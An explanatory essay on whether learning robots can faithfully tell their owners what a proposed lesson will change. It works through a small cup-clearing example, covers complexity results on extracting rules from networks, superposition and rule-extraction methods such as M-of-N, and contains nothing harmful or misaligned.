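# Can a learning system explain to its owner what it proposes to learn, and why learned rules are hard to state

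## What the owner asks for, and what a learning step provides

A learning robot changes its behaviour with experience. For example, a household robot might tidy the kitchen differently based on how its owner reacted the day before. "Owner" here means the person who is responsible for the robot and decides whether it may adopt a lesson, so the owner has an interest in hearing about the lesson before it takes effect.

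The owner would like the robot to give an account of a lesson, stating what it observed, what hypothesis it drew from that and what it will do from now on, with reasons. The robot might say, "Last night I cleared an empty cup and you approved. I conclude that you want empty cups cleared. From now on I will clear every empty cup I find." If the owner disagrees with some part of this, perhaps because the cup was only in the way that evening, the owner can refuse the lesson before anything has changed.

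People in a new job can easily give accounts like this, for example by asking, "So you want these filed by date?" Most robots cannot, at least not as a by-product of learning. They learn by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings, which produces only new settings. Any sentence about what the robot learned has to come from an additional process, and may not describe it accurately.

Explainable AI, the research field closest to this problem, develops methods for making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of this work explains a single decision after it has been made, such as a diagnosis or a loan refusal. Explaining what a system proposes to learn is harder in one respect, because the explanation concerns decisions the system has not made yet, in situations that may never have come up.

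### What the account has to achieve

An account should be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produces the behaviour. An account can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers on language software often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning, a convincing but false one may be the worst case. A robot's owner is in a similar position, because a plausible but false account leads the owner to approve a lesson without knowing what it is.

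Reading the account closely does not help much in judging whether it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

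They also doubt that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They advise asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. When the explanation is a set of rules that yields decisions, one measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the model. More than six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers can only test it indirectly, and the tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts from one task or model to the next.

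The account must be understandable as well as faithful. A printout of every number inside the robot would be perfectly faithful but of no use to the owner. Writing the account as rules helps, but only up to a point. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine neural networks with rules, logic and similar methods, points out that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that an account is understandable. A reader would struggle to follow a rule with thirty conditions in unfamiliar terms.

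The account must also be complete enough for the owner to decide on. "I will clear empty cups" is easy to understand and might be true, but it is incomplete if the same lesson also makes the robot stop clearing plates when guests are present. An owner who approved it would be agreeing to a change they hadn't been told about. The account doesn't need to cover every case, only those in which the owner would object.

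The account should also justify the rule by giving reasons to adopt it, which are different from the causes that produced the rule.

All of this has to reach the owner before the change, so the account should describe a state that the robot is not in yet. One way to do this is to compute the new settings on a copy, keep the copy out of service, and describe the copy.

### Learning by rules and learning by weights

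How easily a system can explain its learning depends largely on how it stores its knowledge. Stan and colleagues describe the standard division between symbolic and sub-symbolic systems. Symbolic systems work with discrete items that a person can read, such as written rules and facts. In sub-symbolic systems, of which neural networks are the main example, knowledge is spread across numerical weights, and no explicit fact is stored in any one place.

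The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a simple example of a symbolic rule for sorting reviews: if the word "love" appears and "don't" does not come before it, classify the review as positive. If a program learned by adding rules like this to a list, it could provide most of the explanation its owner wants by printing the new rule. MYCIN, an early medical program, used rules that people had written, and it could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis.

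Rules of this sort are fragile. Jurafsky and Martin note that situations change, that features interact in complicated ways (the "don't" is already one such interaction), and that people find it hard to write rules that hold up across many situations. Symbolic systems also do poorly with raw sensory data. A robot looking for a cup in a camera image starts from a great many brightness values, and nobody knows how to write a rule that turns those into "cup".

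So robots mostly learn by changing weights. A neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, repeats these steps on the results, and outputs numbers that stand for an action. The weights determine how inputs turn into outputs. To train the network, a program shows it an example, compares its output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This shift is called an update, as is the total shift over a whole training run. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples, and it is the natural way to fit a general-purpose robot to a particular household.

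Engineers are already working on robots that keep learning after deployment. *SOP* (2026) is motivated by the example of a household robot that has to fold laundry, organise shelves and assemble furniture as reliably as an appliance. It presents a system in which robots in a fleet send their experience to a central learner in the cloud, along with records of people stepping in to correct them. An owner's robot may therefore change because of something that happened in another person's home. The robot model in *VLRLA* (2026) instead keeps its weights fixed after deployment and adapts by consulting a memory of past interactions and the feedback on them.

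An update uses the current weights, an example and a desired output to calculate a change to each weight. The calculation doesn't include or require an explicit hypothesis about what the owner wants.

### Two lessons about a cup

A single logistic unit is small enough to follow by hand. It is also a reasonable miniature of a neural network, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a series of such units stacked on top of each other. If anything, it makes the robot's task of explaining itself look too easy, because it has only four adjustable numbers and every input has a name.

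Suppose the unit decides whether the robot clears a cup. It has three inputs, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- the cup is empty
- the owner is out of the room
- it is after eight o'clock

The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and then adds a bias, a fourth learned number that does not depend on the inputs. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the total, *z*, to a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of clearing. The robot clears the cup if the probability is above 0.5, leaves it alone if the probability is below 0.5, and picks at random if it is exactly 0.5.

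Learning follows one formula:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − prediction) × input

The target is 1 if the owner approves of clearing and 0 if the owner objects. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 1 here to keep the arithmetic simple. The bias changes by the same formula, with its input fixed at 1. All four numbers start at 0, so the robot begins with a probability of 0.5 for every cup.

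One evening after eight, with the owner out of the room, the robot happens to clear an empty cup. The owner comes back and approves. All three inputs were 1, the prediction was 0.5 and the target was 1, so each weight and the bias rise by 0.5.

That is much more than the owner meant. All four numbers are now positive, so the total is positive whatever the inputs are, and the robot would clear any cup at any time. For a full cup before eight with the owner sitting next to it, all three inputs are 0, and the bias alone gives a probability of 0.62.

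The next evening, the robot clears a full cup, again after eight with the owner out. The owner objects, so the target is 0. The inputs were 0, 1 and 1, the total was 1.5 and the prediction was 0.82, which makes the difference −0.82. The weight for "empty" stays at 0.5 because the formula multiplies the difference by the input, which was 0. The weights for "owner out" and "after eight" and the bias all fall from 0.5 to −0.32.

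It is not easy to see from 0.5, −0.32, −0.32 and −0.32 what the robot will now do. But three yes-or-no inputs give only eight possible situations, so we can work out what it will do in each.

| Cup | Owner | Time | Probability after the approval | Probability after the objection | Robot now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | out | after eight | 0.88 | 0.39 | leaves it |
| empty | out | before eight | 0.82 | 0.47 | leaves it |
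| empty | in the room | after eight | 0.82 | 0.47 | leaves it |
| empty | in the room | before eight | 0.73 | 0.55 | clears it |
| full | out | after eight | 0.82 | 0.28 | leaves it |
| full | out | before eight | 0.73 | 0.35 | leaves it |
| full | in the room | after eight | 0.73 | 0.35 | leaves it |
| full | in the room | before eight | 0.62 | 0.42 | leaves it |

The robot's rule is now to clear a cup only if it is empty, the owner is in the room and it is before eight. Nobody taught the robot this rule, and it contradicts the owner's approval, since the situation the owner approved, in the top row, has dropped to 0.39. Under the formula, the objection lowered every number whose input was 1 at the time. That included the numbers for the late hour and the owner's absence, although the owner had no complaint about either.

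### The sentence and the four numbers

Someone who had watched both evenings would have offered a different lesson: "You want empty cups cleared." An owner would agree with it, since it fits both the approval and the objection and identifies the one thing that differed between them.

The sentence describes the robot poorly. It matches what the weights produce for all four full cups but only one of the four empty ones, a fidelity of five out of eight, or about 63%. An owner who approved the lesson based on this sentence would expect the robot to clear empty cups, but it would leave most of them where they were.

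However, a learning rate of 1 is very large. With a rate of 0.1, the same two lessons in the same order produce weights that match the sentence in all eight cases, but only narrowly, with every probability between 0.49 and 0.52. Running through the pair of lessons three times at a rate of 1 also produces a full match. But if the objection comes before the approval at a rate of 1, the robot clears every cup in the house, including the full ones. So the sentence is true of some robots that had these two lessons and false of others, depending on the step size, the order of the lessons and the number of repetitions. An observer in the kitchen would not know the step size or the number of repetitions.

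Researchers have found much the same problem with robot arms. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) let people correct a robot by pushing it while it carried a cup. The robot scored each possible path on weighted features, such as the distance to the table and the angle of the cup. After a push, it compared the path the person seemed to want with its own planned path, and changed each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature. This method has the same form as the cup formula and the same weakness. Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot then changes its weight for the cup's angle too. The paper's term for this is unintended learning.

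In one simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When the robot updated every feature, this person had to correct it during 5.24 timesteps on average, partly to undo what they had taught it by mistake. When the robot updated only the feature that had changed most, the average fell to 3.56 timesteps. The two methods performed identically with a simulated person who pushed perfectly. In a study with twelve real participants, updating one feature worked better when the robot had both the table distance and the cup angle wrong, but when only the table distance was wrong, the robot that updated every feature learned that distance more accurately.

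An earlier comparison in the same paper bears more directly on the owner. Ten participants worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that gave way and then went back to its old path. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they rated the learning robot 5.10 and the other 1.70. But they did not find the learning robot any more predictable, and they had only its movements to go by, with no explanation. One participant remarked that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". The sample was small and unusual, since it consisted of ten people with technical backgrounds.

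Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous before the system computes anything from it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot can learn any of these and still fit the correction perfectly. They tested four learning models on a scene in which a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When given only corrections to the arm, all four learned to avoid the spot where the laptop and cup had stood, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the laptop was moved instead and the robot's motion stayed fixed, one of the four came close to the right preference. "Keep away from the laptop" would have sounded like a fair summary of the lesson in every run, including those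 where the model had learned to avoid a location.

The update contains no sentence, so something else has to supply one. The easy option is a separate component that has learned to write explanations from human examples. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this design favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. For the two evenings with the cup, such a component would very probably write "you want empty cups cleared", for the same reasons a person would, without using the four numbers.

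A system can also do the reverse, keeping the link to the learned state but giving up the sentence. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) considers a household robot that learns to set the table from several family members over a week. Nobody is present for all the lessons, so each teacher has an outdated idea of what the robot knows. The robot corrects this with a statement, which is a pair of demonstrations in order of preference. An algorithm picks the pair, and it may only pick one that nothing in the robot's current belief contradicts. In the study, 101 people took turns with a simulated second teacher. Statements aimed at the teacher's outdated idea brought the robot's final preferences closer to the correct ones than either no statements or a plain summary of the robot's average belief. In people's own rounds, these statements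 led to more progress than no statements, but not more than the summary. So it does seem to help teachers to be shown what the robot has learned. But an owner who sees two table settings, one marked as better, still has to work out what difference is meant, and gets no reason for it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot says in plain language which feature it is unsure about before it asks for more demonstrations, for example whether it should keep a mug away from the laptop. This is useful to a teacher, but it happens before the learning and doesn't tell the owner what the robot will do once it has learned.

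For a robot that learns by adjusting its weights, the owner's request comes down to two questions. Who or what writes the sentence, and what ensures that different weights would have led to a different sentence?

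## Why a trained network holds no short list of rules

The obvious way to make a sentence depend on the weights is to read it off the weights. This would be tedious but routine if a trained network were a list of rules in an awkward notation. It was nearly routine for the four numbers in the cup example, because eight situations fit in a table. Larger networks cause several separate problems, some of which are less serious than they look. The rules may be too numerous to print or too hard to find. The concepts in them may share units with other concepts, or have no name. Sometimes no rule of a useful length exists.

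### Counting cases and counting rules

Each yes-or-no input doubles the number of possible situations. Three inputs give eight, and thirty give 1,073,741,824. That is too many for a person to read through, but a computer checking a million a second would finish in about eighteen minutes. With sixty inputs, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. A robot with a camera has far more inputs than that, and most of them can take more than two values.

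A single rule can cover many situations, so they don't have to be listed one by one. "If the cup is empty, clear it" covers half of all situations, however many inputs there are. But some simple policies can't be written as a few if-then rules. Suppose a robot watches for ten signs that dinner is over, such as empty plates, folded napkins or someone standing up, and starts clearing the table when at least five of them hold. If each rule has to be a list of conditions joined by "and", this policy takes 252 rules, one for each way of picking five signs out of ten.

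A list of rules for "at least 5 of 10 signs" cannot be short. If exactly five signs hold, a rule that covers the situation must mention all five, because otherwise it would still apply when only four held. Each of the 252 combinations of five signs therefore needs its own rule. For "at least 15 of 30", the number is 155,117,520.

A single network unit can do the same job. If each sign has a weight of 1 and the bias is −4.5, the total is positive exactly when five or more signs hold. The rule also takes one line in English. It becomes 252 rules only when conditions can be joined only with "and", and a richer rule language removes that restriction. Alexander and Mozer, who worked in the 1990s on putting weights into symbolic terms, used expressions of the form "at least *n* of these *m* conditions". "A and B, or B and C, or A and C" then becomes "at least two of A, B and C". Such expressions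 suit network units, which add up their inputs, and people can read them.

This answers the objection about size well as long as the weights are roughly equal. If they aren't, the robot could use a points system, as doctors do for some diagnoses. An owner could still read a rule that gives two points for an empty plate and one for a folded napkin, and has the robot clear the table at five. In a network with a second layer, though, the results of many points systems become inputs to others, and few owners would follow that. Each richer language makes the description shorter but harder to understand. The richest is the network's own list of weights, which is complete but unusable for any owner.

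### Finding the short version

Even if a short rule exists, it may be hard to find. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It calls a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P equals NP, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

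Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is, in many cases, NP-hard, and so is extracting rules directly from the data. The difficulty therefore doesn't come entirely from the network's weights.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer certain questions about a model's decision. It covers three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram), single units like the one in the cup example, and networks with several layers.

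| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs change the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do at most *k* of the inputs settle the decision by themselves? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
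| With these inputs fixed, in how many situations is the answer yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to check. For instance, one situation where "empty" and "after eight" both hold and the robot decides differently is enough to refute the claim that they settle the matter. Confirming the claim means ruling out every such situation. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because they involve searching through candidates, and testing each one is already coNP-complete. #P-complete problems require a count, and theorists widely believe they are harder than all of these.

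The second row comes closest to what an owner means by "why?", because the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is the most informative reason for it. For a single unit, this set is easy to find by ranking the inputs by how strongly each one pushed towards the decision, then taking them from the top until they settle it. In a network with several layers, how strongly an input pushes depends on the other inputs, so there is no fixed ranking.

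Decision trees do badly in this row, which is a little surprising because people usually offer them as the readable alternative. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) covers decision trees, decision sets and decision lists, and shows that some types of explanation take too much computation to be practical even for these models, while others are manageable under the right conditions. A robot that stored its lessons as a tree could print the tree, but it might still have difficulty finding the shortest reason for what it did.

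Sampling partly gets around the difficulty in the last row. To estimate how often the robot will clear a cup when the owner is in the room, one can test it in ten thousand random situations of that kind, which gives the share to within about one percentage point. But sampling misses rare behaviour. If the robot does something terrible in one situation out of a billion, ten thousand trials will almost certainly not find it.

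An owner needs to know about more than one decision. Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, warn that a robot's explanation of one decision does not guarantee that it will decide similarly in a similar situation, and that people who generalise from the explanation may go badly wrong. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the complexity analysis from single decisions to a model's overall logic, and shows that one can be harder to explain than the other for the same model.

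Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that even checking a given general rule against a network is coNP-complete when the network is built from ReLU units, a common kind that outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The same holds for "at least *n* of *m*" rules.

The proof converts any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula, and that can never reach 1 if the formula has no solution. The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" is then true of the network exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the classic NP-complete problem, so a fast way to check rules would also solve that problem quickly. Wurm also shows that, once the rules may use general linear conditions, it is coNP-hard to tell whether a set of rules is free of contradictions,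 or whether it fixes an output for every input.

Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers who do this often look for a circuit, a subset of the units that can by itself reproduce some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) report in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all of them. The search is no easier in this respect for shallow networks, or when a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham think the gap between matching on one input and matching on all inputs partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not elsewhere. An explanation based on last week's situations could fail its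 owner in the same way when new situations arise.

These results all concern the worst case, so they mean that no method is fast on every network, including networks deliberately built from logical formulas to be as hard as possible. Training may never produce such networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would like an analysis of what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input versions of their circuit problems can be translated into logical formulas, and programs that solve such formulas do reasonably well on many practical problems. They grant that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

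Short rules may exist even when finding them is computationally hard, and an imperfect answer can still be useful. Adolfi and colleagues describe a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is enough to produce the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be indispensable, though other units may be superfluous. Finding one takes only polynomial time. For an owner, the equivalent would be an account that includes at least one condition that matters, along with some that don't. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular method of finding circuits, which removes one component at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes, gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

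Faster methods continue to appear. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one called CircuitLasso, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines. By Adolfi and colleagues' reasoning, a method that always finishes this quickly is probably not solving the hard problem, but it may still find something useful. The complexity results give an owner good reason to distrust anyone who guarantees the shortest complete account of a network, but they are a much weaker reason to give up on accounts altogether.

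### One concept in many units, many concepts in one unit

So far every input had a name, such as "empty", but most units inside a network don't. Smolensky (1988) gives the classic description of this in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* ("connectionism" is an older name for research on neural networks as models of the mind). A traditional program has one symbol for a cup and handles it as a single item. In the networks Smolensky describes, the activity of many units replaces the symbol, and each unit stands for something finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky calls these finer parts subsymbols. An operation that a traditional program performs in one step, such as fetching an item from memory, becomes many small numerical operations.

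On Smolensky's account, the network satisfies many soft constraints at once, each of which favours an outcome with a certain strength and can be outweighed by the others. A hard rule may roughly describe the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't use the rule to produce that behaviour, so it will typically deviate from the rule.

"I clear empty cups" could be a fair summary of what a robot usually does and still have exceptions that no extra clause would capture. An exception in a rule-based program has its own place, such as a line reading "unless there are guests", but in a network it may result from hundreds of small influences that happen to add up differently on a particular evening.

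In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987), though a founder of the symbolic tradition, found the idea of a level of cognition between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore. He was even more interested in Smolensky's suggestion that a symbolic description cannot stand on its own, especially where people rely on intuition. Smolensky wrote that it was far from clear whether such networks had the power for high-level tasks. That doubt is out of date, but his description of how they hold knowledge is still useful.

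Conversely, one unit can serve many concepts. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress a set of features into fewer units and then recover them. When the features rarely occurred together, the network stored more features than it had units, an effect they call superposition.

In one case, five features shared two units. The network gave each feature its own direction in the plane spanned by the two units, like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present also registers at about 31% of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) along the directions next to it. A threshold can filter out that much, provided neighbouring features are rarely present at the same time. The network can therefore represent three more features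 than it has units, but each unit shows a mixture of several features.

If the concepts of a cup and a vase share units in the network, an update that changes how the robot treats cups may also change how it treats vases. An explanation that covers only cups would then be incomplete, and the owner could not tell this from the lesson or from their own feedback.

Researchers have tried to separate the mixed concepts. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the units as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in 2024 by the AI company Anthropic, used this tool to extract up to 34 million features from one of the company's language models. Many were recognisable, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that such features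 did worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests, and gave the approach a lower priority.

Work on circuits has continued, as CircuitLasso shows. A circuit is a set of connections between parts of the model, so someone still has to work out what each part contributes. These tools can identify many individual concepts in a network, but they do not provide a complete dictionary from activity to words. An owner would need such a dictionary to be sure that a lesson about cups was only about cups.

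### Skills that may have no compact rule

Even with such a dictionary, there might be no short rule to find. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, while a small network with a million weights, at 16 bits each, holds 16 million. The network's behaviour might still fit on a page, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and training may favour orderly ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

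Arithmetic is a good test because it has a compact method that children can learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with no special training in arithmetic (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts like "226 − 68 =".

The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that produce its answers to arithmetic prompts. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted towards the other prompt's answer. They called the components with large effects the circuit. When they set every component outside the circuit to its average activity, the circuit in Llama3-8B still accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. In the middle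 and late layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total.

These neurons responded to patterns in the numbers rather than subtracting in the ordinary sense. One became active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as one of the numbers in the prompt falling within a certain range. Each neuron that fitted the prompt slightly raised the score of the right answer, 158, and together they made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these, and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

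The explanation "I subtract the second number from the first" matches the model's answer on every prompt in the study, because Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. It is still wrong as a description of the process. A faithful description would list thousands of weak tendencies for subtraction alone. Each would fit in a sentence, but the list would not help anyone predict where the model would start to make mistakes.

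The classification is fairly generous. People chose the types by looking at the patterns, and a neuron counted as an example of a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the expected ones (the threshold was 0.6). The models are also old, and newer ones may do arithmetic differently.

Some networks do learn a compact method. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. They found that it turned the numbers into rotations and combined the rotations using trigonometric identities. This method is unfamiliar, but a mathematician can write it in a few lines. However, that network trained for a very long time on a single, perfectly regular task, unlike a household robot that learns from a few corrections.

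Good predictions aren't evidence of a compact rule either. Kepler described the planets' orbits, and Newton later found the law behind them: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used, as if the network had a different makeshift physics for each.

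The force predictions came from the network after further training, so they don't directly reveal what it used to predict orbits. But they do show how it carried what it had learned into a new task, which an owner also wants to know about the robot. Someone who had watched this network predict orbits would have wrongly expected it to pick up the right law of force easily.

### Concepts without a word

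Weber and Wermter illustrate a practical version of this problem with a humanoid robot called NICO. Suppose someone asks NICO for an object and it grasps the wrong one. If it misunderstood the request, existing methods can pick out the words that influenced it most, and NICO can say them aloud. If it misrecognised the object, the same kind of method produces a heatmap of important pixels. There is no good way to put this into speech, because one pixel means very little to a person and a patch of pixels could mean several things. Weber and Wermter therefore favour explanations in the form of rules and relations, which a robot can say aloud.

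Stating a rule requires words for the things in it, and a network may rely on a distinction that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such distinctions in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Then they showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions afterwards.

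So people can learn at least some unnamed concepts from examples. Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting robot relied on the same idea when it showed its teachers pairs of settings. But four grandmasters are a very small and unusual group, and finding better moves doesn't prove that they had learned AlphaZero's concept rather than another that leads to the same moves. The method also takes time and effort, and an owner may be less willing to put that into table settings than a grandmaster is to put it into chess.

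In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a prompt has the intended effect. One of their words controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes its answers more varied. Such words give people a convenient way to refer to and control something inside the model, but a new word means nothing to an owner who has not yet learned it. Someone must first explain the concept with examples or older words, and after that the new word saves repeating the explanation.

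I doubt that missing words are a serious obstacle in most homes. English has no single word for a cup that somebody has put down and means to come back to, but that phrase is clear. A missing word causes real trouble only when no reasonably short phrase will do either, and then the problem is again the lack of a compact description.

### People cannot state their skills either

It may seem unfair to demand all this of a robot when people can't do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

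Riding a bicycle is the usual example. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* quotes a rule that a good rider apparently conforms to: steer so that the curvature of your path is proportional to the angle at which you are off balance, divided by the square of your speed. At twice the speed, the same lean needs a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule. The essay asks whether a cyclist is like a cook who follows a recipe without being conscious of it, or like a falling stone, which conforms to a law without following anything. If cyclists are like the stone, they can't state the rule because there is no rule in them, and the same could be true of a network.

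People are also unreliable about the reasons for simple choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by theorizing about plausible causes rather than observing the actual one, which means their explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

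This excuses the robot from explaining much of how it does things. An owner doesn't expect a cleaner to explain how they keep their balance on a ladder or tell a cup from a bowl, and has no reason to expect it of a robot. But the robot has much less excuse for not saying what it is going to do. A cleaner who can't say how they recognise handwriting can still promise never to throw away paper with handwriting on it, and can keep that promise. Smolensky notes that knowledge in words is available to many people, that different people can check what follows from it, and that beginners can use it. This is why laws and the rules of organisations are put into words. An owner who has to approve a lesson needs access to the knowledge in it and a way to check what follows from it.

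The owner also has better grounds for trusting the cleaner than the robot, because people have long experience of how other people generalise. A cleaner who is thanked for clearing an empty cup will not conclude that they should clear empty cups only before eight o'clock, but the four-number robot learned that rule after two lessons. However, an engineer can copy a robot's network, run the copy through a million situations and switch off parts of it to see what changes, none of which is possible with a cleaner. The comparison with people is therefore a reason to expect little from a robot's introspection, but not to accept less evidence about what the robot will do.

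Policy and skill can't be separated completely, because applying each word in a stated policy takes a skill that nobody has stated. An owner who approves "I will clear empty cups" is relying on the robot to treat roughly the same cups as empty as the owner would, but they may differ on a cup with one mouthful of coffee left.

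## Extracting rules from a trained network

Since the late 1980s, researchers have been turning trained networks into rules meant to give the same answers. An owner could read these rules instead of the weights if they are short enough to read and match the network closely enough, even if not exactly.

Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's weights. Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs and fit rules to the outputs, without examining the weights. Decompositional methods tie the rules to what the network computes, but they require units that are simple enough to interpret. Pedagogical methods work on any network, but their rules depend on which inputs the program tries.

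### Reading the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, presented the M-of-N method, which looks for "at least M of N" rules like the one for clearing the table. The task is easier because their program, KBANN, first builds the network from an expert's rough rules, with a named unit for each conclusion. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights. The method assumes that the names still fit after training and that each unit is nearly always either fully on or fully off.

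It then treats each unit as follows:

1. Group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop any group that can never change whether the unit switches on, and any group that makes no difference on the training examples.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the biases, to make up for the changes so far.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it switches on if the weighted conditions add up to more than a threshold.
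6. Where possible, replace the weights and the threshold with "at least M of N".

An earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, works through a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights of A, C and F average 6.1, and those of the other four average 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones totals 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large weights alone total 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C and F".

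The cup robot's unit can be read in the same way. After the objection, its weights for "owner out" and "after eight" were equal, so they form one group, and the total is positive only if the cup is empty and neither of those conditions holds. This is the odd rule the robot follows, and an owner who read it would probably refuse the lesson. However, the second test in step 3 would wrongly drop "empty", because with the final weights that input doesn't change the robot's decision in either of the two lessons. It matters only when the owner is in the room before eight, and the training examples include no such case.

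Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The method reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules, some of which are still weighted sums. They call the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network. They compared the method with an older one that lists sets of inputs sufficient to switch a unit on. The older method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the same problem, much as "at least 5 of 10 signs" turned into 252 rules.

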